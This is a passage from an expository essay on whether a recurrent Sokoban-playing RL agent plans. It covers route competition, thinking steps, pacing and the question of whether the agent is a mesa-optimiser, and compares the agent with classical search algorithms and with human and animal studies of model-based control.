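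A simplified version shows how a small difference grows. Suppose $d$ and $r$ are the activations for down and right at the box's square, each limited to the range from 0 to 1, and that every tick computes

$$d \leftarrow 1.5\,d - 0.5\,r, \qquad r \leftarrow 1.5\,r - 0.5\,d$$

The weights are invented, but they have the same signs as in the network. The difference between $d$ and $r$ doubles at every tick until it reaches the limits:

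| Tick | Down | Right | Down, without suppression | Right, without suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.550 | 0.600 | 0.550 |
| 1 | 0.625 | 0.525 | 0.900 | 0.825 |
| 2 | 0.675 | 0.475 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.775 | 0.375 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.975 | 0.175 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last two columns leave out the negative terms. When Taufeeque and colleagues did the same to the real network, by setting the weights between the box-down and box-right channels to zero, both routes stayed active. The network had therefore represented two complete alternatives at the same time, and in the intact network these weights eliminated one of them.

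When routes down and to the right are equally good, the network's weights strengthen "down" slightly more than "right", so the agent goes down. The agent doesn't always settle on a route so quickly. In another level with two equally good paths, Taufeeque and colleagues saw it walk three steps to the right, return to where it started and then go left.

There was no sign of the winner-takes-all weights in the first 10 million training steps, but the pattern was complete by 19 million, less than 1% of the way through training. Most of the networks the researchers trained from other random starting points have it too.

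### What standard algorithms store, evaluate and guarantee

Breadth-first search explores all states one move from the start, then all states two moves away, and so on. The first solution it finds is therefore a shortest one, provided every move counts equally toward a solution's length. A bidirectional search runs this process from both the start and the goal, which can greatly reduce the number of states explored. If every state leads to three new ones and the solution takes ten moves, searching from one end may reach about 59,000 states at the tenth level. Searching five moves from each end reaches 243 states at the last level of each search, or 486 in total.

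| Method | What it stores | What it evaluates | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | explored states and those waiting their turn | whether a state is a goal | a shortest solution, if all moves cost the same |
| A\* | the same, with a score for each state | steps taken plus estimated steps left | a shortest solution, if the estimate is never too high |
| Bidirectional breadth-first search | two sets of explored states | whether the two sets have met | a shortest solution, with a suitable stopping rule |
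| Value iteration | one value for every state | every action in every state | convergence to the best possible values, if $\gamma < 1$ |
| DRC agent | activations for each direction at each square | whether a path connects or meets an obstacle, and which direction is strongest | none known |

Aichmüller and colleagues point out that A\* and related methods are complete (they find a solution if there is one) and that dead ends don't stop them. The DRC agent has no such guarantee. On larger boards, its path activations fade after 10 to 15 squares, and the original network failed a 40×40 version of the backtracking level. Taufeeque and colleagues got the network to solve this version by scaling up its recurrent weights, but with even larger weights the plan could get stuck in a loop.

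The agent and A\* also search through different things. In Sokoban, A\* searches through arrangements of the whole board, and four boxes and a player have about 38 million possible arrangements on an empty 8×8 area. The agent's box channels instead represent up to four directions for each of 64 squares, or 256 combinations, with a few channels for each. "Bidirectional search" therefore accurately describes how the agent finds one box's route, but it doesn't mean that the agent works backward from a solved board, which would require pulling the boxes away from the targets one at a time and tracking all their positions.

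### Planning without a list of candidates

Neither value iteration nor the DRC agent keeps a separate list of routes. In the corridor with the left door locked, suppose value iteration starts with all values at zero and uses a discount factor of 0.9. Each round changes the values as follows:

| Round | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 | Square 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
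| 3 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

The values spread from the open door one square at a time, and each update needs only the neighbouring squares. An agent on square 3 can then compare 0.9 on its right with 0.729 on its left and go right, which is the best route, without the algorithm ever listing either route.

In *Value Iteration Networks* (2016), Tamar, Wu and colleagues built this computation into a neural network. On a grid, the network first produces a map of rewards $\bar R$. It then repeats a convolution with one output channel for each action, followed by a maximum over the channels:

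$$\bar Q_a(x) = \sum_{y \in N(x)} \Big[\,W^R_a(y-x)\,\bar R(y) + W^V_a(y-x)\,\bar V(y)\,\Big], \qquad \bar V(x) = \max_a \bar Q_a(x)$$

Here $N(x)$ is a small block of squares around $x$. The weights $W_a$ take the place of a transition model, because they determine which neighbouring squares contribute to the value of action $a$. After repeating the update a fixed number of times, the network uses the action values at the agent's square to choose a move. Tamar and colleagues designed the form of the update, but the network learned the reward map and the weights, either from examples of good moves or by reinforcement learning.

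The DRC agent's path channels work much like a value iteration network. Both networks have a channel for each direction, spread information with small convolutions and select a direction at each square. But the DRC agent learned the selection step, which is built into a value iteration network, and its paths grow forward from boxes as well as backward from targets. In a value iteration network, two competing routes appear as competing action values at the square where they separate. The DRC agent also chooses between two routes for a box at the square where they separate.

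Requiring each plan to be a separate object seems too strict. Value iteration takes every route into account and reliably finds the best one, so it would be odd to say that it doesn't compare them.

### Why shorter routes win

Taufeeque and colleagues think the path activations resemble a Q function, with the square as the state and the channel's direction as the action. Positive activation from targets and negative activation from obstacles spread along the path, and the network then chooses the direction with the strongest activation.

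But the activations don't measure reward as a true Q function would. The researchers tested this in a level with a route of length 13 on the left and one of length 7 on the right. Suppose these lengths count pushes, the last push completes the level and the agent has no extra walking to do. With the training rewards and a discount factor of 0.97, the shorter route is worth about 8.5 and the longer one about 6.5. If the activations followed these values, the agent would choose the shorter route.

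The researchers wrote both routes into the network's memory, leaving each two squares short of the target. The network completed both and then chose the longer one, which had reached the target with the stronger activation. When they left the longer route three squares short and the shorter one two squares short, the network chose the shorter one. The choice depended on how much of the path was still missing, not on its total length.

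Normally the network has to build both paths from the beginning. The kernels extend them at about the same speed, so the shorter one usually connects first. The winner-takes-all mechanism then strengthens it and removes the other. The agent's preference for short routes comes from this timing, so the activations need not represent path length or the step penalty.

This doesn't rule out search, because breadth-first search also finds the shortest route without adding up rewards, by exploring shorter routes first. But breadth-first search keeps strictly to this order, while the network's choice of route also depends on other things, such as the weaker kernels for turns and the unequal strengths of the directions. Taufeeque and colleagues report that moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can change which plan the network chooses for no good reason.

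The result also explains why the 2024 value probe could fail even if the network compares routes. The probe was trained to predict the critic's output, which depends on how many steps are left, but the activations that determine which route the network chooses don't encode length.

### Search for a route and search for a solution

The evidence is much stronger for the route of a single box than for the solution of a whole level:

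| Requirement for search | Route of one box | Order of the boxes and choice of targets |
|---|---|---|
| Several candidates | yes, two routes at once | not established |
| Evaluation of predicted outcomes | partly, through obstacles and connections | suggested when the agent changes a box's target |
| Selection | yes, by suppression | mechanism unknown |

For routes, the agent meets the 2024 definition of search, which allows heuristics, if the strength of a plan's activation can count as its "value". In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found neither simultaneous plans nor a mechanism for choosing between them, but both appear in the level with two equal routes. Their conclusion therefore no longer seems right for routes.

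The agent doesn't meet a stricter definition that requires search to go through predicted states, since nobody has found predicted boards in the network. An appendix to *Path Channels* lists four things that a search algorithm needs, and the agent has something that can fill each role for one box. The path channels can represent states, the extension kernels can serve as the transition model, the preference for straight lines can serve as the heuristic for what to explore next, and the activation strengths can serve as the value function for the final choice. But "state" then means the position of a box on the current board.

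This matters in Sokoban because the hardest decisions often concern several boxes. The best route for one box may block another. An agent that searched well for routes but chose their order by learned habit would still solve many levels.

### Whether the agent is a mesa-optimiser

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced the term "mesa-optimiser" in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score highly on an objective it explicitly represents. A mesa-optimiser is an optimiser that training has produced. The training process is also an optimiser, since it searches for good weights, and its objective can differ from the mesa-optimiser's.

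The definition deliberately excludes systems that only behave as if they were optimising. For example, a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but doesn't search for ways to do so.

Taufeeque and colleagues claim that the DRC agent settles whether mesa-optimisers exist among agents. They cite its planning process and its activations, which they regard as a learned value function. They note that this function omits the training reward's penalty of 0.1 per step, but they consider the difference harmless.

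There is a good case that the agent meets the first half of the definition, at least for routes, but it is less clear that it has an explicit objective. The original definition requires some part of the network to represent what makes one plan better than another. The agent better fits the looser definition that Taufeeque and colleagues use, in which a mesa-optimiser is an AI that learns to pursue goals through internal reasoning. Its activations do represent plan quality to some extent, since they favor paths that reach targets and avoid walls. But by the researchers' account, the preference for short routes comes from the order in which paths connect, so an important part of the agent's apparent goal isn't represented as an objective.

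The missing step penalty is also weak evidence that the agent has a goal of its own. Aichmüller and colleagues use weighted A\*, a search method that scores a state by $g + w\,h$ with $w$ greater than 1. Because this gives more weight to the estimated distance left than to the steps already taken, the search may return a route that is longer than necessary. Such a route results from trading some accuracy for speed, not from a preference for long routes. The DRC agent's choice of the longer route could be a similar error, and it happened only after the researchers had altered the agent's memory.

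A better test would change the objective without changing the search. Researchers could edit the channels that mark targets, and the encoder's direct signals to the path channels, so that the network represented an empty square as a target. If the network then built a path to that square, compared several routes and pushed a box there, it would be using the target representation as a goal for its search. If only the nearest arrows changed, the search and the objective would be harder to separate, and the case for calling the agent a mesa-optimiser would be weaker.

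## What the agent does with extra time to compute

An agent that builds its routes square by square should make better choices when it has more time to compute. Guez and colleagues tested for this and for their two other behavioural signs of planning, success on unfamiliar levels and learning from little data. Later studies have looked at what the network does with the extra time.

### How the agent compares with other networks

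Guez and colleagues trained several kinds of network on the unfiltered levels and tested them on levels they had never seen:

| Network | Structure | Solved after 20 million steps | Solved after 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | recurrent, with a grid-shaped memory | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet | very deep, without memory | 14% | 96% |
| CNN | convolutional, without memory | 25% | 92% |
| I2A | runs a learned model forward | 21% | 84% |
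| Flat LSTM | recurrent, with no grid in its memory | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC | built like a search tree | 1% | 57% |
| Value iteration network | built like value iteration | 12% | 56% |

The two networks modelled on planning algorithms did worst, and the ResNet solved nearly every level without any memory. Success on unfamiliar levels by itself is therefore poor evidence of planning, since it may show only that a network's structure suits the game. In mazes on a 32×32 grid, a task well suited to value iteration, the value iteration network solved 80% after a million steps and the DRC agent solved 30%. After 10 million steps the DRC agent was slightly ahead, at 99% to 97%.

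Guez and colleagues trained networks on 900,000, 10,000 or 1,000 levels to test how well they learn from little data. With 10,000 levels, DRC(3,3)'s solve rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on the test levels than on the training levels, while the gap for the smaller DRC(1,1) was 33.5 points. DRC(3,3) also lost less performance when boxes were added. It was trained on levels with four boxes, and its solve rate fell by 3.5% on levels with seven. The drop was 18.5% for DRC(1,1) and, in an earlier study, 34% for I2A.

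These results may come from the architecture rather than from planning. When Guez and colleagues trained the same two networks to imitate an expert player, without reinforcement learning, DRC(3,3) again generalized better.

### Thinking steps

The third test bears more directly on planning because it compares a network with itself. Guez and colleagues replaced the first few actions of trained networks, up to ten, with actions that do nothing. The board stays the same during these thinking steps, and DRC(3,3) runs three more ticks at each one. Across five networks, each tested on the same 5,000 medium levels, performance improved by about 5%. The flat LSTM did not improve, so memory alone isn't enough to make use of the extra time.

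Two later papers give a more exact figure for the increase in solve rate, 4.7%, but disagree about how much thinking produced it. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues reported this increase with six thinking steps, and a slight drop in the solve rate beyond 16. *Path Channels*, also by Taufeeque and colleagues, reports it for a network that received the first observation ten times. Both papers credit the finding to Guez and colleagues, who reported only "about 5%" for up to ten steps, which doesn't settle which number of steps is right.

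The 2024 study also looked at levels that the agent solves with six thinking steps but fails with none. Without the extra time, it pushes the first box onto a target about four steps too early. It takes a nearby reward before it has worked out whether the push will block another box.

Bush and colleagues confirmed that their own copy of DRC(3,3) solves more medium and hard levels when given thinking steps. They also trained two other versions for 100 million steps. With five thinking steps, DRC(9,1), which has nine layers and one tick per step, solved 5.3% more medium levels, while DRC(1,9), which has one layer and nine ticks per step, solved 0.8% more. Five thinking steps give DRC(1,9) 45 extra ticks and DRC(9,1) five, so the benefit doesn't depend on the number of ticks alone.

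### Corridors that punish a hasty push

An average over ordinary levels doesn't show what the agent uses the extra time for, so Bush and colleagues built levels in which the obvious first push makes the level unsolvable. A corridor has one entrance, with a target on the entrance square and a box next to it. A second box and target are at the far end. If the agent pushes the near box onto the near target, it earns a reward but blocks the corridor. It has to push the near box out of the way first.

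They made eight such levels with corridors of four lengths, then reflected and rotated them. The table gives the number of thinking steps the agent needed to solve at least half the levels of each length. The last column adds the three ticks that the agent always runs before a move.

| Corridor length | Thinking steps needed | Ticks before the first move |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 |
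| 10 | 2 | 9 |
| 14 | 3 | 12 |

(For the second row, Bush and colleagues write length 4 in their text, but this is probably a slip, since they built corridors of length 6.) The agent needed about three more ticks for every four extra squares, roughly as expected if a path had to grow along the corridor about one square at a time.

The decoded plans fit this explanation. In five example levels with corridors of length 14, the agent's planned path at first leads straight into the near box. During the thinking steps, another path grows backward from the far box. When this path reaches the entrance, the first part of the plan changes to pushing the near box aside. The agent failed all of these levels without thinking steps and solved them with five thinking steps.

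The contrast was even sharper on a larger set of 200 "Cutoff" levels, made from 25 designs with the same trap. The agent solved none of them by default and the vast majority with thinking steps. The trap makes this difference unusually large. On ordinary medium levels, where a hasty push is often harmless, the gain is only about 5%.

Bush and colleagues then tried to replace the extra time with an edit. At the corridor entrance, they added the arrow that the network would have if the path had already grown back that far. The agent could then solve levels that it otherwise failed, without any thinking steps. This edit worked very well in the second layer. Another edit, meant to make the agent push the near box aside, did no better than random vectors in that layer, but it worked much better than the first edit in the third. They suggest that the network detects conflicts between its paths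 in or just after the second layer and reroutes boxes in the third.

This is better evidence for planning than the rise in the solve rate, because it shows something the extra time provides. If thinking steps helped only because they let the network's memory settle after starting empty, a single arrow in the right place should not replace them.

### The plan improves tick by tick

The same thing happens on levels without a trap. Bush and colleagues gave the agent five thinking steps at the start of 1,000 episodes and used their single-square probes to decode its plan after each of the 15 extra ticks. The F1 score of the decoded plans, measured against what the agent went on to do, rose over these ticks in all three layers. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the paths leading from boxes also become longer with thinking time.

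The F1 score, however, measures only how well the decoded plan predicts the agent's behaviour, so an agent that settled firmly on a bad route would also score well. Judging the quality of the plans also requires the solve rate, which shows that the agent usually settles on a better plan than its first.

Bush and colleagues also checked when these abilities appear during training. They saved a copy of the agent every million steps for the first 50 million, and trained new probes for each copy. The copies whose plans were easy to decode were mostly the ones that solved extra levels when given five thinking steps. Their plans also improved the most between the first tick and the fifteenth.

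This correlation is suggestive but not very strong evidence that the plans cause the benefit. Almost everything about an agent improves early in training, so many unrelated skills would rise together. The measure can also overstate the benefit. It counts levels that the agent fails by default and solves with thinking steps, apparently without subtracting those that it solves by default and fails with thinking steps. A change that affected which levels the agent solves, but not how many, would therefore score above zero.

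Taufeeque and colleagues trained a copy of the agent for 2 billion steps. Most of the benefit from forced thinking steps appeared within the first 70 million, and it kept growing until about 200 million. It then stayed steady on hard levels but slowly shrank on medium ones. The researchers speculate that the agent gradually learned to decide for itself when to take extra time, so forcing it to do so would help less.

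### Pacing

The trained agent sometimes walks in a small circle, or steps away and comes back, without touching a box. Taufeeque and colleagues call this pacing and argue that the agent does it to gain time to compute before moves it can't undo, even though each step lowers its reward by 0.1. The number of ticks per step is fixed, and the original game has no action for standing still, so the agent can only get more ticks by walking.

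On the medium levels they recorded 13,702 such cycles, most of which began within the first five steps of a level. Several experiments tested whether the agent needs the walking or only the time:

- When they forced the agent to take six thinking steps at the start, about 75% of the early cycles disappeared.
- When they stopped the agent just before a cycle and gave it the same number of thinking steps instead, it followed the same route afterwards for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. Half of the training levels have solutions no longer than that.
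- They trained new networks with an extra action that does nothing. A move always cost 0.1, while standing still cost between 0.05 and 0.1. The cheaper it was, the more often the agents stood still, and the total number of steps spent in cycles or standing still hardly changed.

Together, these results are good evidence that most pacing is to get extra time to compute. Some cycles remained in every experiment, and Taufeeque and colleagues accept that a few are probably accidents.

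During cycles on hard levels, the F1 score of the decoded box directions rose by 0.96 points per step, compared with 0.60 points at the same stage of other episodes. The claim that plans change 60% faster during cycles comes from this difference. The plan also grew by 2.03 squares per step, compared with 1.37.

The 60% figure is less impressive given that the plans had different starting points. Plans scored 51.1 when a cycle began and 68.1 at the comparison steps, so the plans in cycles had more room to improve. Both close about 2% of the remaining gap to a perfect score of 100 per step. The comparison therefore doesn't show that walking in circles speeds up the computation, and there is no reason why it should. The low starting score is more interesting, since it means that the agent tends to pace when its plan is poor.

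A simple mechanism could explain this without the network judging its own plan and deciding to wait. If no path is strong enough to produce a push, some weaker signal may move the agent to an empty square and back. Training would preserve this behavior if it helped often enough.

A rough calculation shows why the agent doesn't pace more. Suppose solving the level is worth 8 from the current position, failure is worth nothing, and the agent would succeed 70% of the time if it acted now. Acting is then worth 5.6. Stepping away and back incurs about 0.2 in penalties and, with a discount factor of 0.97, reduces the value of success to about 7.5, so it is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success above 77%. Forced thinking steps incur neither the penalties nor the discounting, so they can help an agent that already paces as much as its rewards justify.

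### Iterative computation that isn't planning

Guez and colleagues took the benefit from thinking steps as a sign of "one of the essential properties of a planning algorithm". The property may be essential to planning, but many other computations have it too, such as a program that calculates a square root by improving its approximation with every round.

Mazes offer a fairer comparison. Researchers have trained recurrent networks on easy puzzles and then run them for more iterations on harder ones. In *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, Bansal and colleagues (2022) tried to do this without "overthinking", where performance declines if the network runs for too long. In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson and colleagues (2024) dispute the common view that success on puzzles harder than those in training is evidence that a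 network has learned an algorithm. Taufeeque and colleagues summarize them as arguing that these networks don't generalize or implement correct algorithms.

A maze solver could benefit from extra time without comparing routes. One simple procedure works in rounds, each time filling in every open square that has only one open neighbour, except for the start and the exit. A blind alley eight squares long disappears after eight rounds, from its tip back to the junction. If the maze has no loops, only the correct route remains. Stopping early leaves some blind alleys open, so more time gives a better answer. But if two routes lead to the exit, the procedure leaves both open however long it runs, because it has no rule for choosing between them.

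The recall network in the earlier two-door corridor example would also benefit from thinking time if it copied its memorised route into memory one arrow per tick. We therefore can't tell from this benefit alone whether an agent searches, fills in dead ends or gradually recalls a stored answer.

The results on corridor length rule out some explanations other than planning, but a network in which information simply took time to travel would also need more ticks for a longer corridor. Behaviour alone would not distinguish the two, but planning better explains the combined results. The extra ticks lengthen a path that predicts the agent's moves, the agent's first push changes when the path reaches the entrance, and adding an arrow there has the same effect as waiting.

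### Why a search needn't get worse with time

The slight decline beyond 16 thinking steps raises the opposite question. If the agent plans, why should more time ever harm it?

Some classical algorithms never return a worse solution after exploring more states. Breadth-first search and A\* stop at their first solution, which is already a shortest one under the conditions given earlier. Depth-first branch and bound finds a solution quickly, stores it, and keeps searching, replacing it only when it finds a better one. Its answer after a million states is therefore at least as good as its answer after a thousand. Weighted A\* can continue after its first solution in the same way.

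Value iteration has a weaker guarantee. Each round multiplies the largest error in its values by at most $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.97$, no more than 5% of the original error remains after 100 rounds. However, the action that looks best in some state may change to a worse one between rounds.

Some planners can make worse choices when given more time. A chess program that looks a fixed number of moves ahead and scores the resulting positions may choose a worse move after looking one move further, if its scores for the new positions are misleading. Monte Carlo tree search can favor a bad move until it has run more simulations. So the DRC agent may still be planning even if its performance declines with extra time.

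Branch and bound stores its best complete plan while it looks for a better one, but nobody has found a place where the DRC agent does this. Each tick updates the activations that hold the current plan, so a good plan can fade or be replaced by a worse one. Training put little pressure on the network to prevent this over long waits, because waiting reduces reward.

More time also can't make up for a path that is too long for the network to represent. To run the agent on larger boards, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced its output layer, which accepts only one board size, with a simpler readout of the next action. They tested it on zig-zag levels, whose solutions are long but involve no difficult choices. The agent solved all of these levels up to 15×15 squares but failed from 16×16 on, no matter how many thinking steps it had. A breadth-first search could solve the larger levels by exploring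 more states.

Guez and colleagues' results on the hard levels show what a conventional search gains from extra time. DRC(9,1) solved 80% of the levels in under 48 minutes of evaluation. Levin Tree Search, an explicit search algorithm that used the much smaller DRC(1,1) to suggest moves, solved 94% but took 10 hours.

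## Adapting when rewards or the environment change

Psychologists usually test for planning by changing the problem. If an animal chooses actions by the desirability of their outcomes, as in Mattar and Lengyel's definition of planning, it should choose differently once an outcome is no longer desirable, even before it tries the action again. An animal that only repeats previously rewarded actions will continue until it learns from experience that the action is no longer rewarding.

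### Latent learning and devaluation

In 1930, the psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran three groups of hungry rats through a maze once a day. One group always found food at the end, another never did, and the third found food only from the eleventh day on. By the twelfth day, the third group made about as few wrong turns as the group that had always found food. These rats had apparently learned the layout before there was any food to find, which psychologists call latent learning.

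A plain Q-learner can't do this. Its values would still be zero after ten days without food, and it would need several rewarded runs to carry the new value back to the start of the maze.

Outcome devaluation makes a familiar reward less desirable. In experiments by Adams and Dickinson (1981), rats learned to press a lever for food pellets. The rats then ate the same pellets away from the lever and received an injection that made them ill. When they got the lever back, pressing it delivered no pellets, so they couldn't learn by trial and error that pressing now led to something unpleasant. They still pressed less than rats that had not come to associate the pellets with illness, so they must have combined two things they had learned separately: that the lever produces pellets and that the pellets are bad.

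Practice can remove this sensitivity. Adams (1982) found that devaluation reduced pressing in rats that had earlier made 100 rewarded presses, but had little effect after 500. Psychologists call the flexible behaviour goal-directed and the inflexible behaviour habitual. Sutton and Barto, quoted in the online post *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?*, say that preceding stimuli control habits, while consequences control goal-directed behaviour.

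Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) identified goal-directed control with model-based learning and habits with model-free learning. They proposed that the brain has both systems and follows the one whose estimates are less uncertain. The model-based system learns more from a few experiences, so it dominates early on. With practice, the model-free system's stored values become reliable, and using them avoids the errors that accumulate when the brain predicts many steps ahead. This explains why a habit forms after 500 presses but not after 100.

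The proposal also gave researchers a way to infer an algorithm from behaviour, and the reliability of that inference matters for trained networks too.

### The two-step task

*Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced a task that could detect both kinds of control in the same person. In the version that *Hunger improves reinforcement-driven but not planned action* describes, the participant first chooses between two rockets. Rocket A flies to planet X 70% of the time and to planet Y 30% of the time, and rocket B does the reverse. On the planet, the participant chooses between two aliens. Each alien has its own probability of giving a reward, which drifts between 25% and 75% over 201 trials, so participants have to keep learning.

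Trials in which a rocket flies to its less usual planet distinguish model-free from model-based learners. Suppose a participant takes rocket A, lands on planet Y and receives a reward. A model-free learner credits the reward to rocket A and takes it again. A model-based learner concludes that Y is good and switches to rocket B, which goes there more often.

For example, suppose each planet has a single value, every value starts at 0.5, and the learning rate is 0.2. A reward raises a value to 0.6, and a missing reward lowers it to 0.4. The model-free learner applies the change directly to rocket A. The model-based learner applies it to the planet and then works out each rocket's value from the flight probabilities. After a reward on Y, rocket A is worth $0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.53$ and rocket B is worth $0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.57$.

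| After choosing rocket A | Model-free values of A and B | Next choice | Model-based values of A and B | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual planet, reward | 0.60, 0.50 | A | 0.57, 0.53 | A |
| Unusual planet, reward | 0.60, 0.50 | A | 0.53, 0.57 | B |
| Usual planet, no reward | 0.40, 0.50 | B | 0.43, 0.47 | B |
| Unusual planet, no reward | 0.40, 0.50 | B | 0.47, 0.43 | A |

Researchers therefore measure how often a participant repeats the first choice in each of the four cases. In a purely model-free learner, this rate depends only on the reward, while in a model-based learner the effect of the reward depends on which planet the rocket reached.

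Daw and colleagues found both influences in people's choices and in a ventral striatum signal that researchers had regarded as purely model-free. According to *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022), people typically fall between the two patterns.

A person who looks model-free in the original task may still be able to plan. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* found in simulations that model-based planning doesn't earn more money in that task, so people have little reason to make the effort.

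### Storing predictions of future states

There is a way to pass the devaluation test without looking ahead at decision time. The successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993, stores for each state how often the agent can expect to visit every other state, with later visits discounted. Let $P$ be the matrix of transition probabilities under the agent's current policy, and $r$ the vector of rewards in each state. The vector of state values is

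$$V = r + \gamma P r + \gamma^2 P^2 r + \dots = (I - \gamma P)^{-1} r = M r$$

The matrix $M = (I - \gamma P)^{-1}$ is the successor representation. As *Reward Bases* points out, an agent that has stored $M$ can recompute its values as soon as the rewards change.

Suppose an agent walks through three rooms in order and leaves after the third. With $\gamma = 0.9$,

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 & 0.81 \\ 0 & 1 & 0.9 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

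If the only reward is 1, in room 3, the rooms have values of 0.81, 0.9 and 1. If the agent then learns that this reward has become −1, it can use the same matrix to compute new values of −0.81, −0.9 and −1 without walking the route again.

Now leave the reward at 1 but change the building, so that room 2 leads straight outside and nobody can reach room 3 from it. The agent starts in room 2 and finds this out. It can learn $M$ by a model-free rule much like Q-learning, as *Learning predictive cognitive maps with spiking neurons during behavior and replays* explains. After a move from $s$ to $s'$, it corrects the row for $s$:

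$$M(s,\cdot) \leftarrow M(s,\cdot) + \alpha\big[\,e_s + \gamma M(s',\cdot) - M(s,\cdot)\,\big]$$

Here $e_s$ has a 1 for state $s$ and zeros elsewhere, and the term for $s'$ is zero if the agent has left the building. With $\alpha = 1$, the second row becomes $(0, 1, 0)$, which correctly gives room 2 a value of zero. But the first row still contains 0.81 visits to room 3, so the agent values room 1 at 0.81 until it walks from there to room 2 again. An agent with a transition model would change one entry of $P$, recompute, and immediately get a value of zero for room 1.

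Even when only the reward changes, an agent can fail to adapt because $M$ is calculated as if its behavior will stay the same. In the earlier corridor with two doors, an agent that always goes left has stored no visits to the right-hand door, so raising the reward there to 10 would not change the value it computes for its starting square. Latent learning should therefore depend on how an animal explored the maze. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* tries to explain this dependence.

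The two-step task can't distinguish an agent that uses a successor representation from one that uses a model. An agent that stores an expected 0.7 visits to X and 0.3 visits to Y for rocket A computes the same values as those in the model-based column of the table above. For this reason, *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* argues that people might make seemingly model-based choices using computations like those of model-free learning.

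### How people respond to new transitions

Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017) used the difference between new rewards and new transitions to test people. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes the procedure. Participants first see two sequences of three pictures, each followed by a reward. Say that pictures 1, 3 and 5 lead to 10 points, and pictures 2, 4 and 6 lead to 1 point. Participants then see only the later parts of the sequences, with one of two changes:

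- *Reward revaluation.* The order of the pictures stays the same but the rewards swap, so 3 and 5 now lead to 1 point, and 4 and 6 lead to 10.
- *Transition revaluation.* The last pictures swap but keep their rewards, so 3 leads to 6 and 1 point, and 4 leads to 5 and 10 points.

Finally, participants choose between pictures 1 and 2, which they haven't seen since the change. In both cases picture 2 has become the better choice.

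| Learner | After reward revaluation | After transition revaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free, with stored values | chooses 1 | chooses 1 |
| Successor representation | chooses 2 | chooses 1 |
| Model-based | chooses 2 | chooses 2 |

The successor representation fails the transition test because it still predicts that picture 1 leads to picture 5, which is still worth 10 points.

In two experiments, Momennejad and colleagues found that people adjusted better to new rewards than to new transitions. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* cites this as a demonstration that people show the weakness a successor representation predicts. An agent that relied only on stored values, or one that used a model perfectly, would not show this difference. But the difference could also arise if people have a model and use it less reliably when transitions change,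 so the result doesn't prove that the brain stores $M$.

Passing both tests shows that someone can combine separate pieces of knowledge, but not that they plan at decision time. A Dyna agent that had discovered the new exit from room 2 could replay the step from room 1 to room 2 while resting. Its stored value for room 1 would then be correct before it had to choose, so it could act by looking that value up.

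### A recurrent network that learns with frozen weights

Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, trained a recurrent network on a version of the two-step task. They used a model-free actor-critic method, the same general kind of training that the DRC agent receives. The first choice led to its usual second state with probability 0.75. One second state gave a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%, with these roles assigned at random at the start of each episode. The network received its latest reward as an input.

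After training, the weights no longer change, so the network has to find the better state in each new episode through its recurrent activity alone. Researchers call this meta-reinforcement learning, because slow training of the weights produces a network that can itself learn quickly.

The network's choices matched the model-based pattern perfectly. Without the reward input, it performed at chance. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) reports that Wang and colleagues extended this work in 2018 and proposed that the prefrontal cortex learns in a similar way. In their account, slow model-free learning shapes the network, and the network's activity then carries out a separate, faster learning procedure.

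The learned procedure can include giving up immediate reward to get information. In another of the 2016 experiments, the network chose among eleven options on each of five steps. Nine options gave a reward of 1, one gave 5, and the eleventh gave at most 1, but the size of its reward indicated which option gave 5. A reward of 0.2, for example, meant option 2. The option that gave 5 changed at random from one episode to the next. The network learned to choose the eleventh option first and then collect 5 on each remaining step. An agent that always chose the highest expected immediate reward would have skipped the eleventh option, which gave 0.55 on average, compared with 1.4 for any of the others.

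However, what the network can adapt to depends on its training. Networks trained on two options whose payoff probabilities always added up to 1 did worse when the probabilities were independent. They had learned to treat a bad result from one option as evidence that the other was more likely to give a reward, which no longer helped.

### Habits over inferred states

Wang and colleagues acknowledged that a network could produce the model-based pattern in other ways. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) had shown in simulations that model-free strategies can look model-based in tasks of this kind. In one such strategy, the agent infers which hidden state the task is in and then follows a habit for that state.

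Wang and colleagues' version has only two hidden states: either X is the good second state or Y is. Suppose both are equally likely at first, and the agent chooses A, lands on Y and gets a reward. The reward had a 90% chance if Y is good and a 10% chance if X is, so by Bayes' rule

$$\Pr(Y \text{ is good}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.9$$

The agent now needs only two habits, choosing A when X is probably good and B when Y is. It switches to B, as a model-based learner would. If it starts from even odds, it also matches the model-based learner in the other three cases. It never predicts where a choice will lead. Training could have taught it the two habits directly, because the transition probabilities were the same in every episode.

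This is a strong objection to interpreting the network's choices as decision-time planning. The agent with two habits resembles the recall network in the corridor, which recognises the situation and retrieves a response that worked before. The agent adapts quickly because it infers the hidden state quickly.

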